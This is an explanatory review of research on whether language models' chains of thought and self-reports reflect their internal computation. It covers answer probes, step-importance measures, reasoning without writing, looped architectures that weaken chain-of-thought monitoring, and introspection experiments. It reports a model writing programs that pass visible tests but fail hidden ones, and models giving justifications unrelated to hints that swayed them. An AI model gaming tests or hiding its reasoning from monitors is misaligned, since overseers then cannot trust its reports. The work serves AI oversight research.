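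One of the easier questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave over 90% confidence in one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that was correct for version 2. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the question was about version 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer.

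Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of text *performative*, though training can explain the behaviour without an intended audience. Training rewards a reasoning model for its final answer, which gives it little incentive to stop writing early or to indicate that it already has an answer.

Signs of doubt in the text are some evidence of real doubt. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 4.5% of its steps when the probe's confidence was below 90% at any point, and in 2.0% when it stayed above 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues take this to mean that such moments are genuine when they appear, but the figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because some of these moments occurred when the probe's confidence stayed high.

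On the easier questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident would have saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the harder ones, stopping at 80% confidence would have saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even when a model needs to write to find an answer, much of its text can come after it has found one.

Text that a model writes after its answer has settled can't have led it to that answer. A reader who sees the model reject three options one by one will naturally think it chose the fourth by elimination, but in a case like "New World Order" that is probably false.

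How much written work a question requires also depends on the model, and for some models it is almost none. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the same recall questions. For the smallest version, the probe's predictions started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text.

### Two checks in a geometry problem

Truncation can show when an answer settles, but it doesn't measure how much each sentence contributed. Du and colleagues define the importance of a step as the change it makes in the probability that the model will reach its eventual answer:

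importance = P(final answer, with the step) − P(final answer, before the step)

To estimate the second probability, they cut the text just before the step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then do the same with the step included.

In one response to a competition geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check its work, in remarks that look equally useful on the page. The first, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", did not change the probability of its final answer. After the second, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. The model had found a wrong sign in the position of one point.

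Most differences are smaller and harder to measure. An estimate of 50% from 50 attempts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the estimates for neighbouring steps can easily differ by 10 points by chance. In a response with hundreds of steps, this would produce many false alarms. Du and colleagues therefore looked for jumps that lasted over the following steps. They counted a step as important only if there was at least a 95% probability that it had moved the chance of the final answer by more than 10 points, up or down.

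By this standard, important steps are rare. Du and colleagues tested small models from the Qwen3 family on 180 maths problems. In the smallest model, about 2% of steps were important with its long-reasoning mode off, and a smaller share with it on. Harder problems had more important steps. Responses to problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, almost always contained at least one, while responses to school word problems did so less often.

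This seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that corrupting GPT-3.5-turbo's steps ruined its answers to school word problems. The models are different, but both results could hold for the same model, because the experiments measure different things. Suppose we test a model on three questions before it has written anything:

| Question | Success if it must answer at once | Success if it can write first |
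|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | 100% | 100% |
| The sum of twenty long numbers | 0% | 100% |
| A geometry puzzle that needs an insight | 0% | 50% |

The model needs to write out its work for both the sum and the puzzle, but only in the puzzle can a step raise the probability of success, when the model happens to have the insight. In the sum, every continuation would work out the same partial totals, so each total makes no difference by Du and colleagues' measure. Yet if someone replaced one of them with a wrong number, the answer would probably be wrong.

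Du and colleagues recognise that a step can be logically necessary but have zero importance by this measure. Their example is a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly every time. They don't consider this a flaw, since the measure is meant to show where the model's course changed. But it means that a chain of thought may be essential to the answer even if none of its steps scores as important.

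The same point affects one of their main conclusions. With long reasoning switched on, the share of the smallest model's responses that were likely to be correct from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Using a larger model without long reasoning also raised the share, from 25% to 39%. Du and colleagues infer that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That doesn't follow, because the 50 continuations include however much new writing the model produces. As with the long sum, the model can be reliably able to solve a problem that it hasn't solved yet. To find out whether it has already solved the problem, someone would have to make it answer at once, as Boppana and colleagues did.

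### Picking out the steps that mattered

The geometry example suggests that someone who reads a chain of thought to learn how a model got its answer may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du and colleagues asked other language models to rate each step's importance from the text. On a standard score for finding rare items, the best model reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

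Training helped mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers trained several models to predict which steps were important and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. In responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these steps were important, which was about as high as possible given the noise. In responses with correct answers, only 8% to 16% were important, though up to 72% should have been possible.

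Wrong answers may be easier partly because the step most likely to be important in those responses was the one that stated the final answer, and that step is easy to spot. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often made up its wrong answer at the very end, without earlier steps leading to it.

Important steps are harder for a reader to identify in correct responses, because a step's importance depends on what the model would probably have written otherwise, and the page shows only what it did write. If the model would have corrected the wrong sign a few lines later anyway, the same remark about point A would have been unimportant. Someone who knew the model's usual output well might guess this, but couldn't learn it from the sentence itself. These results come from small models on maths problems, and more capable readers may do better.

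Du and colleagues also measured the importance of reasoning steps when a prompt contained a hint. On questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, adding the hint reduced the share of the smallest model's responses with at least one important step from 58% to 15%. The hint usually determined the answer before the reasoning began. A chain of thought could therefore mention the hint, and so pass the usual test of whether a model admits using it, even if none of its sentences affected the probability of the answer.

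### More work without writing

Whether a model needs to write out its work depends on how much it can do without writing, and that has grown quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, with its reasoning switched off, can do many more tasks than earlier models could, including tasks where it must immediately give a number and so can't work through the problem in its answer.

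The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, measured this ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long people need for problems that a model solves half the time. On competition maths without a chain of thought, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

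Another test gives a similar but very uncertain result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used 37 sets of tasks, many of them not mathematical, and put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so those were too easy to measure the limit of its ability. To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. The assumption is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on it. Before Astra, the same research project had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

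One set of tasks requires following a chain of look-ups, much like the numbered boxes. Without writing out their work, GPT-5.5 got 63% of these right and Astra got all of them right, with chains of up to ten links. Accuracy on competition maths rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles, so some tasks that take people a few minutes still seem to need written work.

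A half-hour horizon doesn't mean that the network performs half an hour's worth of steps in sequence. A person may take that long because they try one idea at a time, whereas a network can pursue many at once or recall a similar problem. The limit in the serial argument applies to the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, not to the total amount of work.

In the filler test, researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition maths problem, and Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the improvement must come from the extra processing that the added tokens allow. Someone reading the transcript would see the question, the numbers and a correct answer, but none of that processing.

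OpenAI also reports that when Astra is free to write, its chains of thought are shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, which makes it harder to infer what the model did. In most of the tests OpenAI describes, this disadvantage largely disappears when the two models' longer chains of thought are compared at similar lengths. One exception is a set of health questions to which OpenAI added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even in its longer chains of thought, Astra justified them with reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion.

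### Running the same layers again

The serial argument also assumes that each token passes through the stack of layers once. In a design called *recurrent depth*, or a looped Transformer, the network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Suppose the 60-layer network from the box example runs its middle 20 layers eight times. Each token then passes through 40 + (8 × 20) = 200 layers. The network can make all 200 moves before it writes anything, so it no longer has to write out the three box numbers.

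Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used this method in part of Astra, and that this alarmed safety experts because the model would not write out some of its reasoning steps. The method is attractive because it uses less computing power for each prompt.

It isn't clear how much of Astra's ability to work without writing comes from this design. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra is much better than earlier models at following instructions about how to word its chain of thought, and is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture aren't responsible. OpenAI also found that this control increased along with the ability to solve tasks without writing. But its claim about the architecture covers only control over the text, so looping could still have contributed to what the model can do without any text.

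Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs could weaken the argument from necessity. The most extreme would do all their reasoning in internal numbers and might never need to put a thought into words. A network that loops a fixed number of times is a milder case, because a chain of steps too long for its loops still has to pass through the text.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies regularly publish externally checked information about how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. It suggests measuring *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest chain of steps that a model can complete without writing any readable text. In the box example, looping raises this depth from 60 to 200. Readers could use this figure to identify problems that take too many steps for the model to have solved without writing any out, although it wouldn't show what the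 model does with its depth.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected. They base this on the institute's tests of models before release.

### Training the text to be informative

If models have less need to write out their reasoning, developers could train them to do it anyway. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict. They try to increase I(A; C | P), the information that the chain of thought C gives about the answer A to someone who already knows the prompt P.

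For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought and answers. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is after its own chain and after the others:

reward = [log P(answer | prompt, its own chain) − log (average of P(answer | prompt, chain) over all the chains)] ÷ length of the answer

Suppose a model writes four chains, and a one-token answer has probability 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer has probability 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because the choice of chain makes no difference.

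A model could increase this reward by developing a private code, such as starting with "Well" whenever it is going to give B as its answer. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, while leaving it free to change the chains it writes.

The reward measures information, and a report can be informative without causing anything, as the loan screener's income line is. But that line would give no new information to an observer who had the whole application form. Anwar and colleagues' measure assumes the observer knows the prompt, so it excludes information that the report and the decision both draw from the prompt.

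A language model calculates the probabilities for its answer only from the prompt and the text so far. If different texts after the same prompt make different answers likely, the texts must cause the difference. Calculating an answer's probability after a different chain is also an intervention, like Zaman and Srivastava's swapped chains.

But this shows only that the text as a whole affects the answer. Suppose a chain of thought gives three reasons and ends with "so the answer is C". That last sentence alone may make C almost certain, whatever the reasons were. A chain with only that sentence could earn just as much reward without explaining why the model chose C. The reward therefore can't ensure that the reasons in the text are the ones that led to the answer.

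Informative text can also be useless to a particular reader. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar and colleagues showed that a reader can detect what the model is doing only if the text contains some information about the output, but that this isn't sufficient, partly because the reader may fail to extract that information.

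In one experiment, the researchers did trace a change in behaviour to the text. They started with a model that usually wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed others. Its chain of thought rarely revealed this. After the new training, the share of programs that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The researchers then had one version of the model write programs after reading the other version's chains of thought. Most of the gain came from the new chains, and even the original model tended to write working programs after reading them.

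The text was clearly part of how the model reached its decision. But the training made the text more informative largely by changing what the model did, which Anwar and colleagues call *replacement*. In *revelation*, by contrast, the model behaves as before, but its text now shows what it is doing. Both probably happened here. Among the bad programs that remained, a language model reading only the prompt and chain of thought identified 37.4%, compared with 1.4% before the training. In the cases of replacement, the model behaved better, but those cases don't show why the original model wrote bad programs.

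Anwar and colleagues also used a version of Du and colleagues' measure to test whether the training made individual passages more important. The table gives the results before and after training. For the science questions, the results come from the setting that allowed larger changes to the model.

| Model and questions | Responses with an important passage | Passages that were important | Average sentences |
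|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgements | 15% → 18% | 7.3% → 4.3% | 33 → 61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, same questions with a hint | 24% → 32% | 8.6% → 5.9% | 35 → 78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 41.9% → 45.5% | 29.0% → 27.7% | 71 → 115 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained to write briefly, science | 37.4% → 41.9% | 26.4% → 30.7% | 24 → 35 |

More responses contained an important passage after training, but the responses were also longer, so they had more chances to contain one. The share of passages that were important fell, except in the model that had first learned to write briefly. The 95% intervals before and after training overlap for every percentage in the table, so this is weak evidence that training made the reasoning matter more.

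Before training, GPT-OSS-20B had important passages more often with the hint than without it. This also complicates Du and colleagues' finding about hints, because they saw the opposite in the small Qwen3 model. The difference could be due to chance, but a hint evidently doesn't always determine the answer before a model starts writing.

There is stronger evidence that the training made the text more informative. Anwar and colleagues had two language models read part of a third model's chain of thought and predict whether its response would be safe. Both predicted better after the third model had received the training, on all three sets of harmful requests tested. One of them, for example, improved from 60.5% to 70.2% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

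*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes training aimed more directly at the reasons for a model's answer. Each pair of examples has one ordinary prompt and one with an added influence, such as a cue that favours an answer. The training encourages models to describe how the addition affected their answers. All three training methods in the paper improved the models' scores on its tests. A model trained this way could still learn to mention any suspicious addition to its prompt, whether or not it affected the answer. To check for this, researchers could include additions that leave the answer unchanged and count how often the model cites them as influences.

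## Language models asked how they reached an answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer, but people also ask language models afterwards how they reached it. An explanation given at that point can't have affected the answer. It could still be accurate, because the network can draw on what its layers calculated when it produced the answer. Researchers can't tell from the explanation alone whether the network does this, so the most useful cases are those where they know from other evidence how the model reached its answer.

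### Adding 36 and 59

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer. Inside the network, however, the researchers found two pathways working in parallel:

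- *Approximate size:* one pathway combined "about 36" with "about 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
- *Last digit:* the other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5.

The network needs both pathways to reach the answer. The numbers ending in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. The 9 in 95 comes from the rough estimate, so the network doesn't have to carry a 1.

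The model's explanation was partly right, since the network did use 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the explanation left out the estimate and included a carrying step that the researchers didn't find.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic without a guide to what should happen inside the network. If so, its explanation came from a theory of how people add.

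### How the researchers found the pathways

The method has four steps:

1. Train a second, more readable network to imitate many of the calculations inside Claude. It has tens of millions of units, called *features*, but only a few hundred are active at a time.
2. Work out what each feature stands for by looking at what activates it. For addition, the researchers used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
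3. Trace which active features contributed to which others, and to the answer.
4. Alter those features inside Claude itself and check whether the answer changes as expected.

The first three steps describe the imitation, so the researchers need the fourth to connect the description to Claude. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the last digit now came from 9 + 9.

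This result alone doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence against carrying came from suppressing the last-digit features, which left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. In the school method, the tens depend on the ones through the carried digit, but the researchers could disrupt either pathway in Claude without much effect on the other.

The 6 + 9 feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's publication year can be found by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

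Other tests gave less clear results. Suppressing the number ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would have given 92. The researchers also altered features in groups and chose the layers where this had the largest effect, so their tests can't confirm every detail.

The method also doesn't explain how the network selects which earlier words to use, and it can miss features whose inactivity matters. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The part it misses could include a carrying step, though the tests make it unlikely that such a step mattered much here.

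Work on other models also suggests that networks don't add the way children do. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represented numbers as points on a helix. They propose that these models add by a procedure somewhat like turning the hands of a clock.

### What an outsider could work out

If Claude had carried the 1, its explanation would have been accurate, but it could still have come from what people write about arithmetic. As with Nisbett and Wilson's observers, the test is whether the model can accurately report more about itself than an outsider could work out. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*.

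*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a language model judged one of its own settings by the style of its text, as any reader could, rather than through the privileged access it seemed to have. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was.

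In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar problem in a more technical experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). The team gave models text that contradicted a known fact, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the true and false answers competed inside the network and sorted the cases into three groups. They showed the models 30 examples and asked which group new cases belonged to.

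Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that received only two names from each case, such as "France" and "Rome", in the form they take before the network processes them. In one version of the task, Llama 3 70B got 46% right and the classifier 50%. Gemma 3 27B got 48% and the classifier 57%. The classifier had an advantage because it could learn from up to 450 examples. But its success means that the models could have done as well without access to their own internal activity.

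### Predicting its own behaviour

In an influential early experiment, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of how it had behaved. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did.

The first model may have done this by working out what it would do. Suppose someone asks it for the second letter of the animal it would name if asked for one. It can pick an animal and report the second letter, while the second model has to guess from the first model's past choices. This is a real advantage, but it only tells the first model what it would do, not why. Someone can likewise find out whether a joke makes them laugh by listening to it, without learning why it is funny.

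Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's team acknowledged this possibility. They also note that the ability came from special training.

Models don't have this advantage in every task. Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

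### Preferences that nobody could guess

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, then asked the models what the weights were. Because the weights were random, the models could not rely on common sense to answer, but they reported the weights accurately.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family. Their models learned to choose for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had a hidden weight for each of five attributes, such as price or noise, and preferred the option with the higher score:

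score = sum of (weight × attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1)

The researchers trained the models only on pairs of options and the correct choices. They then estimated the weights behind each model's own choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to state them. The models were never trained to state weights, and they couldn't work them out from earlier choices in the same conversation.

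The table gives correlations for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, at two points in its training.

| Training checkpoint | Choices and intended weights | Stated weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the first checkpoint, the model mostly followed the rules but couldn't describe them. By the second, it described them about as well as Morris and colleagues' participants described how they chose homes. Smaller models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but never learned to describe the weights. Two of them tended to state weights opposite to those their choices reflected.

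Atkinson and colleagues think the difference depends on where the network stores the preferences. Preferences stored in late layers can still affect a choice, they think, but the layers that would put them into words run too early to use them. To test this, they retrained a 40-layer model that had described its weights badly, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its descriptions became much more accurate.

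The researchers then looked for a way to identify accurate reports without reading them. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one could describe its weights. In each model, they gradually switched on the newly trained part and separately estimated how much each component contributed to the choices and to the stated weights. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

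The average similarity was 0.34 for models that described their weights accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, both the choices and the descriptions depended most on layer 38. In the others, the descriptions depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49.

This is good evidence that accurate descriptions come from the same source as the choices. However, the researchers built every accurate model on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate model on the earlier checkpoint, so the score may partly reflect some other difference between the two.

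A model's choice and its report can share a source without the model observing itself choosing. The model may have learned that Gregor Samsa hates noise, and used this fact both to choose his washing machine and to describe his taste. An outsider who studied the same training examples could learn the same fact. Singh and colleagues report that Plunkett's team recognised a similar limit, that the models might be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring what they were doing.

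### Planting a concept

To test for monitoring, an experimenter can change the network's internal activity during a conversation without changing the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes tests of this kind on Claude models, which Anthropic first released in October 2025. The main one works as follows:

1. Record the network's activity just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The remaining list of numbers, v, represents bread.
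2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. In some trials, add the concept to the activity h in one layer, at a chosen strength α, so that h becomes h + αv.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best layer and injection strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

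To test whether injecting a concept simply made the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The number of "yes" answers didn't rise. The model also still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt allowed it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, which suggests that it wasn't reporting them just to have a reason to mention the concept.

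Most attempts failed. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and then wrote, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, the experiment confirms only that a concept was injected and which one. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up other details, such as an "overly intense" quality.

A second experiment resembles the one with swapped photographs. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the network's activity from before that reply, the model answered that the word was intentional.

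The conversation contained the same words in both cases, so an outsider reading it couldn't have predicted the different answers. The model's answer depended on its earlier internal activity but was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word. Privileged access to its own internal activity therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's explanation is true.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

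Lindsey's main result also holds in models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two very large ones with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in more detail, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
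|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before assistant training | about 40% | – | 42% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the layer that gave the best result and cover only coherent answers. In the fourth row, the researchers removed the part of Gemma's internal activity associated with refusing requests. They suspect that assistant training normally suppresses detection by teaching models to deny having thoughts. In the last row, Gemma had not yet had assistant training, and it reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. With that many false alarms, its reports were not evidence of an injection.

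Qwen and Llama often detected that a concept had been injected without identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75%). Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They think a model names the right concept when it does because the injection makes it more likely to write that word.

A further experiment supports the idea that models use separate mechanisms to detect an injection and to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept they were about to inject. This helped the models identify the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found that the two tasks depend largely on different layers. In Gemma, one set of features produces the answer "no" by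 default, and another set suppresses that answer when the internal activity has been disturbed.

Lederman and Mahowald found more of a bias towards "yes" than Lindsey had. At one layer and injection strength where detection worked well, 29% of Qwen's coherent answers claimed that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either. But at many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. Counting false alarms in trials without an injection can't reveal this bias, because the injection causes it.

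The wording of the prompt also matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a document with information relevant to introspection, and the model's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. A smaller Qwen model did better with the information.

Singh and colleagues question whether even the successful reports show that a model detected an alteration to its internal activity. In Lindsey's trials, that activity was unusual only when someone had altered it, so the model could have been detecting just that it was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections too, even when told to distinguish injection from prompting.

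They add that a very simple rule could detect injections, such as reporting one whenever total activity passes a threshold. A smoke alarm similarly responds to something real without representing a fire, and burnt toast may also set it off. Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection" for systems that represent their own states. They think nobody has yet shown that language models do this.

The threshold rule seems too simple to describe Gemma, given the mechanism researchers found in the model. But even a reliable signal that something is wrong wouldn't give most people what they want from an explanation. A loan applicant needs to know which fact led to the refusal, and these models are bad at identifying causes.

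### Training models to explain themselves

Developers might get better explanations by training models to describe their own workings. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own internal computations, and that the models explained these computations better than outside explainers did.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of this kind of task in *Position*. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Researchers then replace the model's activity at one word and layer with the activity from "Rome is the capital of". If the answer changes to "Italy", that part of the model carried information about the city. The model has to explain how such a replacement would affect its answer, and researchers can check the explanation by making the replacement.

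These explanations can be checked against the results of an intervention, which is an advantage over relying on human ratings of a report. But a trained model might still learn general rules, such as which layers usually hold information about cities. An outsider could learn those rules too, so the comparison with outside explainers is essential. It is fair only if the outsiders are equally capable and equally well trained.

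Another test would change how one copy of the model works internally without changing its ordinary answers. If the copy's explanations changed to match, it would probably be reading its own state, but if they stayed the same, it would be relying on a theory it had learned about the original.

Pres and colleagues propose making this kind of training much more general. They want developers to reward models for *self-consistency*, which includes agreement between what a model does and how it describes what it does. One version of their objective is:

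training objective = usual objective + λ × average consistency

Consistency might be 0 when a description fits the model's behaviour and −1 when it doesn't, with λ setting how much weight this score gets. To test a chain of thought, a developer could change a factor described there as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the text implies.

The usual objective is included partly to prevent trivial solutions. A model could be perfectly consistent by saying that it refuses all medical questions and then refusing them all. Pres and colleagues also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users.

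Consistency can improve through a change in either the model's report or its behavior, as with the driving models rewarded for agreement between their text and path. A model that denies having a bias could learn to admit the bias or to lose it, and Pres and colleagues want to use both kinds of change.

Examples of a model's behaviour are enough to check whether a description fits that behaviour, so a model can earn the reward with an accurate theory of itself, without reading its own state.

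### Checking the text against the inside

Researchers can compare a model's stated reasoning directly with its internal activity. Anthropic did this for a few chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote out how it found the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, as the text implied. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of a calculation. Their method misses much of what happens in the network, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding the square root features.

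Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, automated a comparison of this kind. They used a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which translates a network's internal activity into words by estimating which words that activity makes the model more likely to write later. To identify unfaithful chains of thought, they did the following:

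1. They took pairs of chains of thought on the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful.
2. They found the average difference in internal activity between the two, at several layers and stages of the text.
3. They used the lens to find the words that best matched this difference, such as "provided" and "assess".
4. They trained a simple classifier on how strongly those words showed up in the internal activity, where they did so, and how this changed as the text went on.

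Guessing would score 50% on the measure used, which gives faithful and unfaithful chains equal weight. Across five sets of questions, the classifier averaged 75% using internal activity from Qwen3 and 74% using Llama 3.1. The best alternatives reached 66% for Qwen3 and 64% for Llama 3.1. Small language models that judged the text alone averaged about 58% and 50%.

But most of the chains of thought came from other models. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text into Qwen3 or Llama and recorded the resulting activity. In most cases, then, they measured how one network responds to another's text, not how the original network reached its answer.

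The labels don't come from inside the original network either. In one dataset, a chain of thought counted as faithful if it acknowledged a hint that the model had followed. In the others, expert annotators decided which chains were faithful. The classifier's score therefore shows how well it learned to predict a judgement about the text.

The lens is itself a kind of report, because it translates unreadable activity into words. Its translations are based on average effects in 1,000 short passages of ordinary text and may be wrong for a particular chain of thought. Wang and colleagues recommend treating their results as diagnostic, not as the true explanation of a model's behaviour.

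Researchers could test such a readout on a model with a known influence on its choices, such as the random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into theirs. The readout should reveal the preference if, and only if, the model has it. Changing the internal activity that the readout identifies should also change the model's choices. Anthropic's account of the addition passed a test similar to this second one when suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the last digit of the answer.
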